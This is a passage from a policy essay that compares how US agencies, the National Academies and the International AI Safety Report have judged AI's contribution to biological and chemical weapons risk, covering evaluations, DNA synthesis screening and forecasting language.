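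The office had about six months and relied on consulting experts. CDO Magazine's *DHS Report Highlights AI’s Ability to Amplify Biochemical and Nuclear Threats* (2024) lists contributors from the department itself, the Department of Energy, private AI laboratories, universities and independent organisations that test AI models. These were sensible people to ask, and the companies could draw on their unpublished test results. But consulting them gathered existing opinions and evidence without adding new measurements. Experts can be badly wrong about how much AI helps beginners, as the forecasts for the novice trial later showed.

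#### Barriers to entry

The department's central finding was that widespread access to advanced AI "may create novel risks to the homeland" because hostile people would be better able to "conceptualize and conduct CBRN attacks". Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024) quotes the finding and calls it a "stark warning".

The department's statement is less stark than it sounds, because it gives no date and "may" has no agreed numerical meaning. It also combines two claims that now have different levels of support. The claim that AI could help people "conceptualize" an attack is largely confirmed, since AISI's protocol study showed that AI clearly helps with parts of this work, at least on paper. The claim that AI could help them "conduct" one remains unproven, because the novice trial found no clear benefit in the laboratory.

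The term CBRN causes a similar problem because it covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and a result for one kind would be little evidence about the others. An atomic bomb requires nuclear material that no chatbot can supply, whereas some pathogens exist in nature. According to CDO Magazine, the department concentrated on chemical and biological agents, but the headline finding covers all four kinds of weapon.

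People who described the report made it sound more certain than it was. When the department released excerpts in April, Barr (2024) wrote in ABC News's *Emerging AI technologies make it easier for bad actors* that AI "will make it easier" to plan and carry out such attacks. Mary Ellen Callahan, who led the office responsible for the report, told GZERO in *How the Department of Homeland Security’s WMD office sees the AI threat* that AI "is going to lower barriers to entry for all actors, including malign actors".

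Callahan's version is a better projection than the report's because "is going to" can turn out to be wrong. It still has no date, and "all actors" is very broad. Later evidence that AI improves written plans and protocols does not show that the barriers to practical work have fallen for everyone.

#### Laboratories and regulation

The report also makes statements about the situation in 2024, which are easier to check. One is that a would-be attacker still had trouble getting access to a laboratory. Defense One's *DHS details how AI could amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024) reports this with an important exception, which is that cloud laboratories could let someone develop parts of a weapon without attracting attention.

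Nothing in the public record suggests that the first part was wrong. The second part describes only what could happen, but a regulator could investigate the underlying question of how carefully these laboratories check their customers and the samples they receive. Hopkins and colleagues had raised the same worry with the NSCEB that April. The worry is more credible because two independent groups arrived at it, though neither showed that anyone had misused such a laboratory.

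According to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Releases Report on Impact of AI on CBRN Threats*, the department also pointed to weaknesses in American biological and chemical security rules and their enforcement, which it thought added to the risk from AI. This is the easiest of its claims to check because anyone can read the rules. It was correct about DNA orders, for example, since the standards for screening them were still voluntary in February 2025. Weak rules are worth fixing even if chatbots never help an attacker.

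#### Uncertainty and time frame

The department expressed uncertainty mainly through words such as "may" and "could", and by describing AI's benefits as well as its risks. Defense One reports that the department also expected AI to help defenders prevent attacks. Callahan said the aim was to balance containing risk with encouraging innovation. Readers can't tell from these statements how uncertain the department was. Someone who thought an AI-enabled attack by 2030 had a 1% chance and someone who thought it had a 40% chance could both agree with every sentence quoted above.

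The absence of a date is more surprising, because the report was supposed to help the president decide what to do, and his options depended on how much time he had. FedScoop reports that the report's recommendations built on voluntary promises AI companies had already made to the White House. That approach is reasonable if the danger is some years away and the companies keep their word, but it would be a poor one if the department expected novices to succeed within months.

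The conclusions American bodies reached in the first four months of 2024 are hard to compare. The NSCEB's staff played down the risk from language models, while the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense thought AI could already help develop a biological weapon. The department's "may" is compatible with both views, so it is the least likely of the three statements to be proved wrong, but also the least informative.

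### Why the public assessments say so little

Secrecy is the obvious explanation. ODNI offered policymakers more information "in a classified setting" in the forewords to both the 2025 and 2026 assessments, so a judgement on AI and biological weapons may exist there. It is also possible that the agencies don't know much. In 2026 they wrote that dual-use technologies made it harder for them to detect new weapons and follow their development. Outsiders can't tell whether the agencies are withholding a judgement or have none to report.

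The one-year horizon matters too. Both the 2025 and 2026 editions concentrate on the most direct and serious threats, "primarily during the next year", and a rare event can look negligible over a year and serious over ten. Suppose the yearly chance of a serious biological attack is 3%. An assessment that leaves it out will look right 97 times out of 100. Over ten years, the chance of at least one attack is

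1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 26%

A series of yearly reports could each reasonably leave out a disaster that has a one-in-four chance of happening over the whole period they cover, even though few governments would ignore a risk that large. The problem is worse if the risk is rising, because the change in any single year may be small.

ODNI does look more than a year ahead, however, when it has something definite to say. In the 2026 edition it forecast that the number of missiles able to threaten the United States would grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035, and it gave 2030 as the year by which China aims to lead the world in AI. Agencies can watch missile factories and test launches, and China has announced its ambitions, but agencies have no comparable way to measure how many people could make a biological weapon with a chatbot's help. That probably does more than the official one-year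 horizon to explain why ODNI gives no similar forecast for AI-enabled biological threats.

Changes of administration have affected what the assessments cover. The 2024 edition had sections on climate and on health security, the latter covering outbreaks worldwide. The 2025 edition discussed disease mainly in its chapter on China, which included a statement that the CIA now thought COVID-19 more likely to have a research-related origin than a natural one. *US Intelligence's 2025 Worldwide Threat Assessment* (2025), by the law firm Steptoe, calls the 2025 edition "narrower in scope" than its predecessors and notes that it listed foreign criminals first. In 2026 ODNI followed the order of the president's National Security Strategy and cautioned readers against thinking that every problem in the world directly threatened the United States.

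The omission of the sentence about terrorists and biological weapons in 2025 therefore does not necessarily mean that the agencies had stopped worrying about them. They may have had less room for it. But politics can't fully explain what the assessments include. The sentence on new biotechnology was also left out in 2025 and returned in 2026 under the same president, and the two editions from the Biden years were hardly more specific about AI.

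Officials may also have withheld probabilities to avoid giving attackers ideas. That concern justifies not describing which steps of an attack AI makes easier, but a probability would not help an attacker. The Department of Homeland Security named cloud laboratories as a weak point, which is more useful to an attacker than a statement that misuse is "unlikely before 2028" would have been.

Another, simpler reason may be that intelligence agencies are good at finding out what foreign governments and armed groups are doing, but it takes an experiment to find out whether a chatbot helps an untrained person grow cells. The people who run such experiments work for AI companies, universities and bodies such as AISI. The yearly assessment that the NSCEB's staff proposed would have combined the two kinds of expertise.

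The agencies' omission of AI-enabled biological attack from their lists of the most serious threats for the coming year is at most weak evidence that they had seen nothing alarming enough to outweigh the reasons above for leaving it out. They may have thought such an attack very unlikely, and on the public record, that forecast would have been right every time. But ODNI never wrote that forecast down, and any of the reasons above could also explain the omission.

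### How policy described the threat in 2025 and 2026

The Trump administration acted on biological security several times without publishing an estimate of the risk from AI. On 5 May 2025 the president signed an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*. Weathers (2025), in *Report Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework*, praised the order for making it harder for "bad actors" to obtain genetic material for deadly pathogens. He works for an advocacy group that was trying to influence the new screening rules, so his praise was partly tactical. His concern, that someone might order dangerous DNA, does not depend on AI.

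*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, linked AI to biological threats, which the intelligence agencies had not done. The White House wrote that AI could give malicious people new ways to make harmful pathogens, and that the most powerful AI systems might create new national security risks in the near future, including in the development of biological weapons. The plan's main remedy was DNA screening, which the Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* also highlights in arguing for wider screening laws.

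The White House wrote "might" and "the near future" without giving a probability, defining "near" or saying what would count as a new risk, so its judgement about timing could hardly be proved wrong. Someone who agreed with it could cite the AI companies' precautionary safeguards, and a sceptic could reply that no one had shown a novice making a weapon.

In the July 2025 plan, the White House judged AI's effect on biological weapons serious enough to need new policy. In March 2026, the same administration's intelligence agencies left it out of their public assessment of the country's most serious threats. The two documents don't contradict each other, because the plan looks beyond a single year and the assessment leaves out a good deal. Still, if the White House based its warning on intelligence, that intelligence does not appear in the public assessment.

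The National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, the purchasing rule for federally funded researchers, followed on 5 November 2026 and does not appear to rest on a published forecast either. The government had been moving towards it for years. The health department already recommended that suppliers verify who receives sequences of concern and keep records of transfers, according to ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, and the White House had issued a screening framework in 2024.

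The idea of nucleic acid screening is much older than the worry about chatbots. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces it to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis, showing that the technology could be misused. The paper describes what followed as "a progression of reactive steps" by government and private bodies. A forecast about AI could have made screening more urgent, but screening was already justified without one.

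Forecasts matter more for deciding whom the rules should cover. A requirement on federally funded researchers does not bind private buyers who take no federal money, and such buyers are more plausible attackers than university scientists with grants. The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, a Senate bill from Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar, would close much of that gap by requiring every supplier that sells to American customers to screen, according to the Washington Examiner. If AI is likely to help amateurs within two or three years, Congress has good reason to hurry. If the danger is more distant, Congress could first see how well the federal policy works and what it costs. The bill calls for a government-wide assessment of agencies' legal powers over biosecurity, but that assessment would not estimate how soon AI is likely to help amateurs.

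## Scientific panels convened by governments

Scientific panels usually publish the evidence behind their judgements, which intelligence agencies seldom do, so outsiders can see which study supports which claim and whether later work has superseded it. Two panels working with government support have examined AI and biological weapons since 2023. One, an American committee, listed developments to watch for instead of predicting dates. The other, an international group, has revised its judgement several times as new evidence appeared.

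### The National Academies report

The executive order that led to the Department of Homeland Security's 2024 report also directed the Defense Department to commission a study of AI's benefits and risks in biology. The National Academies published the study, *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, in March 2025. The twelve committee members were specialists in AI, infectious agents and biosecurity, and some worked for companies such as Microsoft and Ginkgo Bioworks. They held public meetings from August to October 2024, and outside experts reviewed a draft.

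The National Academies committee studied biological design tools and considered general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT only as a possible way to operate other tools. It focused on agents that could cause an epidemic or pandemic. Members saw no classified information and wrote that the report was "not intended to be a threat assessment", since it covered what the tools could do rather than who might want to misuse them. The study is therefore useful for judging Sandbrink's concern about the worst harm experts could cause, but it provides little evidence on whether AI helps novices.

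The committee graded three tasks by how complicated the design was.

| Task | Finding in March 2025 | Later public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Design single molecules, such as toxins | Tools can do this, but the harm would probably stay local | Consistent with the finding |
| Make an existing pathogen more harmful | Tools may predict a few specific features | Some designs, but no published laboratory proof |
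| Design a new virus | No tool can do this | Overtaken for viruses that infect bacteria, but not for human pathogens |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that some models can design pathogens more harmful than their natural equivalents. The report mentions no laboratory test of such a design.

The grading reflects how much a designer has to get right. A single protein's function depends largely on its shape, which AI tools now predict well, though they still struggle with how proteins move and change shape. A virus also has to copy itself inside a host and spread to others, which depends on many molecules in both the virus and the host. The National Academies committee added that viral evolution might be chaotic, like the weather, in which case even the best AI could not predict where a small change would lead.

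The committee was more certain about physical production. Someone still has to make and test whatever a tool designs, and the committee thought better design tools would not remove this bottleneck, although better automated laboratories might reduce it.

### The shortage of data

The committee thought design tools were limited mainly by a lack of good data. AlphaFold, by contrast, learned to predict protein structures from about 200,000 measured structures in a public database that laboratories had built up over decades.

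Researchers have many genetic sequences of viruses but few matching measurements of what the viruses do. The committee gave the example of the virus that causes COVID-19. A public repository held more than 15 million of its sequences, but scientists had measured traits such as resistance to antibodies for only a small fraction of them.

Even plenty of matched data may not be enough. Researchers have comparatively large datasets on a family of viruses that doctors use to deliver gene therapy, including which human cells each version enters. They still can't reliably design a version for a chosen cell type in one attempt, so they use AI to generate many candidates and narrow them down through repeated laboratory tests.

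### Conditions instead of dates

The committee recommended an "if-then" method, in which officials name a development in advance and decide what they will do if it happens. It did not predict when the tools would improve. AI models learn from data, so the committee expected useful datasets to appear before new capabilities and give early warning of them. Two of its four examples therefore concern data, and the other two concern AI models.

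| If this happens | Then officials should | Has it happened? |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists establish clear links between viral sequences and severity of disease | Test whether AI can predict or design severity | No public sign by February 2026 |
| Good collections of viral genomes become available with matching outbreak data | Look for AI models of how viruses spread | No public sign by February 2026 |
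| AI models can work out from sequences how pathogens spread and cause disease | Watch for attempts to make pathogens worse | Only for narrow features |
| AI models can "predictably generate" a new virus able to replicate | Assess the risk of weapons development | Arguably, for viruses that infect bacteria |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the main source for the first two answers, does not describe such a dataset, but a company or government could have one without announcing it.

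The third condition shows why a threshold matters. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), published two months before the committee's report, describes a model that predicted 66% of the COVID-19 variants that later became dominant, compared with 17% for earlier models. That is a large improvement on one narrow problem, but the committee did not specify how many such features a model would have to predict, or how accurately, before officials should act.

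#### The bacteriophage genomes

The committee formally concluded that AI tools could not be used to design and build agents "with epidemic or pandemic potential". The AI-designed bacteriophage genomes of September 2025 do not contradict that conclusion, because bacteriophages infect only bacteria, but they may contradict other statements the committee made.

The summary states more broadly that no available tool could "design a virus de novo" (from nothing). The National Academies' news release, *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity* (Fuller, 2025), likewise says that no tool could design "a completely new virus". A bacteriophage is a virus, so this claim was out of date within six months. It may have been wrong when the committee published it, if existing tools could already design a virus but nobody had tried to use them for that.

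The new genomes differ from known ones in many ways, which makes it hard to argue that the broad statement still holds. The committee could reply that the bacteriophage team began with a well-known virus, whereas it used "de novo" elsewhere for design without an existing example to work from. But experts evidently don't use these terms consistently, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the result as both "significantly modified" and made "from scratch".

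The genomes also come close to meeting the fourth condition, which covers any new virus able to replicate, not only those that infect people. They fall short because the condition includes the word "predictably", and the team had to build and test its designs to find the ones that worked. In another chapter, the committee listed "AI-enabled design of fully replicating infectious agents" among the capabilities to monitor. That wording does not require predictability, so the genomes already meet it.

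On a sensible reading, what happened in September 2025 should have prompted the assessment the committee recommended. An assessment is inexpensive and doesn't restrict anyone's research. Waiting until a model could reliably produce working viruses would defeat the purpose of an early warning.

Some later readers missed the change. *AI-Enabled Biological Design and the Risks of Synthetic Biology*, a University of Virginia commentary from February 2026, praises the committee's "clear-eyed assessment of current capabilities" and repeats that no available tool can design a working new virus. It does not mention the AI-designed bacteriophages reported five months earlier.

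#### How well the method works

Conditions do not expire at the end of a year, and officials can check many of them without knowing what an attacker intends. *The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity*, a companion commentary from December 2025, calls the method pragmatic because it avoids blanket restrictions based on hypothetical risks. The method also includes next steps for officials, which most warnings from other American bodies did not.

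But its first test exposed a weakness. The committee expected warning signs in the data, but the bacteriophage team used tools trained on DNA sequences, one of the few kinds of biological data the committee considered plentiful, so neither of the committee's two data conditions had to be met first. The shortage of other biological data may still prevent anyone from designing a virus that spreads between people.

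Tracking the available data also gives little indication of when a breakthrough will come. Scientists had been collecting protein structures for decades before AlphaFold's success in 2021. Someone watching that collection grow would have had years of warning without knowing when the breakthrough would happen. The National Academies committee acknowledged that nobody has a method for determining how much data a model needs.

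The committee also set no thresholds, recommending instead that the Defense Department and the US AI Safety Institute develop benchmarks and decide what would trigger an assessment. Without thresholds, officials can disagree about whether a condition has been met, as they could over the word "predictably". Two of the committee's other warning signs have the same problem. The first, designs that no longer need even minimal laboratory testing, has not happened for viruses. The second, "improved" automated laboratories, could describe almost any year's progress. By January 2025, one automated system had already completed 20 rounds of design improvement in two months, work that would have taken people six to twelve months.

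The committee also wanted the government to fund large, well-organised biological datasets, including some that would help bring about the developments officials were supposed to watch for. This was a reasonable choice, because vaccine developers need much of the same data. The committee suggested weighing the risks and benefits of such work but did not explain how.

### The International AI Safety Report

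Biological weapons are only one part of the international panel's work. Several governments supported the panel, and the British technology department ran its secretariat, but its chair has final responsibility for the text. The panel published the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) in May 2024 and its first full edition in January 2025. Two shorter updates followed, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) in October 2025 and one on safeguards and risk management in November 2025. The second full edition came out in February 2026.

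| Version | Judgement on biological weapons | Main evidence behind it |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | No "clear current threat" | A few early studies with mixed results |
| January 2025 | Models can write detailed plans, but carrying them out still takes skill | OpenAI's tests of its o1 model |
| October 2025 | AI "could soon assist users" in developing weapons | "Preliminary evaluations" |
| February 2026 | AI can lower barriers to expertise, but its effect on overall risk is very uncertain | Virology test, company trials and safeguards |

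#### From no clear threat to detailed plans

The May 2024 judgement sounds more reassuring than the evidence allowed. The panel had found few studies of whether AI helped people obtain information, and none of whether it helped with practical laboratory work. It could therefore report that nobody had shown a threat, but it could not rule one out. Elsewhere in the same section, it wrote more cautiously that the effect of current systems "remains unclear".

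The panel noted that no one knew whether near-term advances would help users fix problems in the laboratory. Experts disagreed about how much text could help, but agreed that models able to interpret images and video would give better advice. AISI's later tests with photographs support that shared view.

Eight months later, the panel wrote that language models "can now provide detailed, step-by-step plans" for chemical and biological weapons. The change came largely from OpenAI's tests of o1, a model released in September 2024. Evaluators preferred o1's plans to those of experts with doctorates 72% of the time, and its laboratory instructions 80% of the time, compared with 55% for GPT-4's instructions. OpenAI raised its rating of the model's biological risk from "low" to "medium".

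This was a large change to base mainly on one company's tests of its own product. OpenAI had not tested whether o1 helped novices, and the panel noted that details of some tests were unavailable. It also warned that models often left out important safety information. A novice who followed their instructions might therefore cause an accident. Tests that count only successes could miss this risk.

The January 2025 edition also reported that some screening programs missed much of the DNA that AI tools had redesigned, and that updates could raise detection to around 97%. These findings apparently came from an early version of the work that Wittmann and colleagues published in *Science* nine months later. Officials who read the panel's review closely could therefore have learned of the problem before the paper appeared.

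#### A more tentative update

The panel came closest to a forecast in its October 2025 update, which states that AI systems "could soon assist users to develop biological weapons" but calls the evidence "limited and contested". This judgement is almost impossible to disprove, because "could" claims only a possibility and "soon" sets no date.

The update's wording is also more tentative than in January, when the panel wrote that the evidence suggested AI was already helping novices create or obtain existing weapons. In the meantime, models had improved and two leading companies had tightened their safeguards. The update does not explain the change, but the panel may have wanted to distinguish a good plan from real progress towards a weapon.

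It did note that AI was automating parts of biological research and that the number of specialised tools was growing, a trend that the bodies concerned with chatbots had mostly overlooked. As a result, the knowledge and laboratory skills that attackers had lacked "may become more diffused".

#### What remained uncertain in 2026

By February 2026, the panel could cite much more evidence, including the virology test and the precautionary safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI had added. Google DeepMind had also added safeguards after its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think model triggered an early warning for chemical and biological risk.

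The panel also changed its view of older trials that had found little or no benefit, now describing them as small, possibly unrepresentative and quickly outdated. It contrasted them with an Anthropic trial in which a model without safeguards gave "substantial assistance" on harmless tasks standing in for steps towards acquiring a weapon. The panel called this a "real-world" study. That term overstates the study's scope, since acquisition is only one stage of an attack. The panel asked for larger studies to confirm the result.

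The panel still could not say how much AI raised the overall risk. It did not know whether existing tests overstated or understated the danger, partly because the tests usually covered one tool at a time, while a real project might combine several. It also reported continuing debate over whether AI mainly helps novices or makes experts more efficient.

The panel wrote its report before the best available evidence on novices was published. It noted that an industry group had helped fund a trial of practical skills whose results had not yet appeared. Active Site published those results the same month.

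### Where the panels differ

The National Academies committee excluded chatbots, while the international panel started with them and added specialised tools. The wider scope has become more useful as the technologies merge. A panel that studied only design tools might assume that only experts can operate them, and it might miss what a chatbot can do with a specialised tool if it studied chatbots alone.

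The international panel also examined who could obtain design tools. It cited a study that rated 23% of the highest-performing tools as having high potential for misuse and found that 61.5% of those were fully open source. By these figures, about one in seven of the highest-performing tools was both potentially dangerous and freely available. Another study found that only 3% of 375 tools had any safeguards.

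The National Academies committee treated practical work, which depends on tacit knowledge, as a barrier that design tools did not remove. It considered AI agents that reduce the skill an attacker needs only as a future possibility. In 2024 the international panel wrote that biological weapons had historically required specialised expertise and hands-on skill, and that no study had tested whether AI reduced this need. In January 2025 it suggested that robots might eventually take over some of the fine movements that scientists learn through years of practice. In 2026 it went further than the committee, writing that AI could already provide "some kinds of 'tacit knowledge'" and citing the virology test.

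Both positions are defensible because the term covers troubleshooting advice as well as manual skill. The international panel's phrase "some kinds" is accurate but would have been clearer if the panel had said which kinds.

The panels also drew different conclusions from missing evidence. The National Academies committee knew of no dataset that could train a model to design a new virus, and took this as a reason to think that no tool could design one. That inference was sensible for published science, although the bacteriophage result showed that it could be wrong even there. It is even weaker for secret state programmes, whose data the committee could not have seen.

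When evidence was missing, the international panel usually said that the risk might be higher or lower than the tests suggested. This is more cautious, but it gives officials less to act on, and no single result can disprove it. The committee's firmer statements were more useful, partly because readers could easily see when one was out of date.

### Were they too cautious or too alarmed?

Jia and colleagues object that specialists rely too heavily on attackers' inexperience. This objection applies more to the National Academies committee, which treated physical production as a major barrier, than to the international panel. The committee's report contains a partial answer. The committee focused mainly on agents that could cause an epidemic, and it argued that the basic problems of producing and delivering a biological weapon had not changed in recent years. That answer is less convincing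 for a small attack with a toxin, which the committee thought AI could already help design.

The opposite criticism is that warnings about AI understate what an attacker would still need. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites experts who argue that novices would have serious difficulty getting equipment and regulated materials and carrying out complex procedures. It also cites others who think AI makes weapons development "somewhat easier" than internet access alone does. The panel did not choose between them. The two views are compatible, because a difficult task can become somewhat easier and still be beyond most people.

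Excessive alarm also does harm, and the National Academies committee heard about one example. The developers of AlphaFold3, a newer version of the protein model, had planned to stop people from using their online service to design certain viral sequences. The restriction initially shut out experts who wanted to develop a vaccine against mpox, and they got access after a delay of several weeks.
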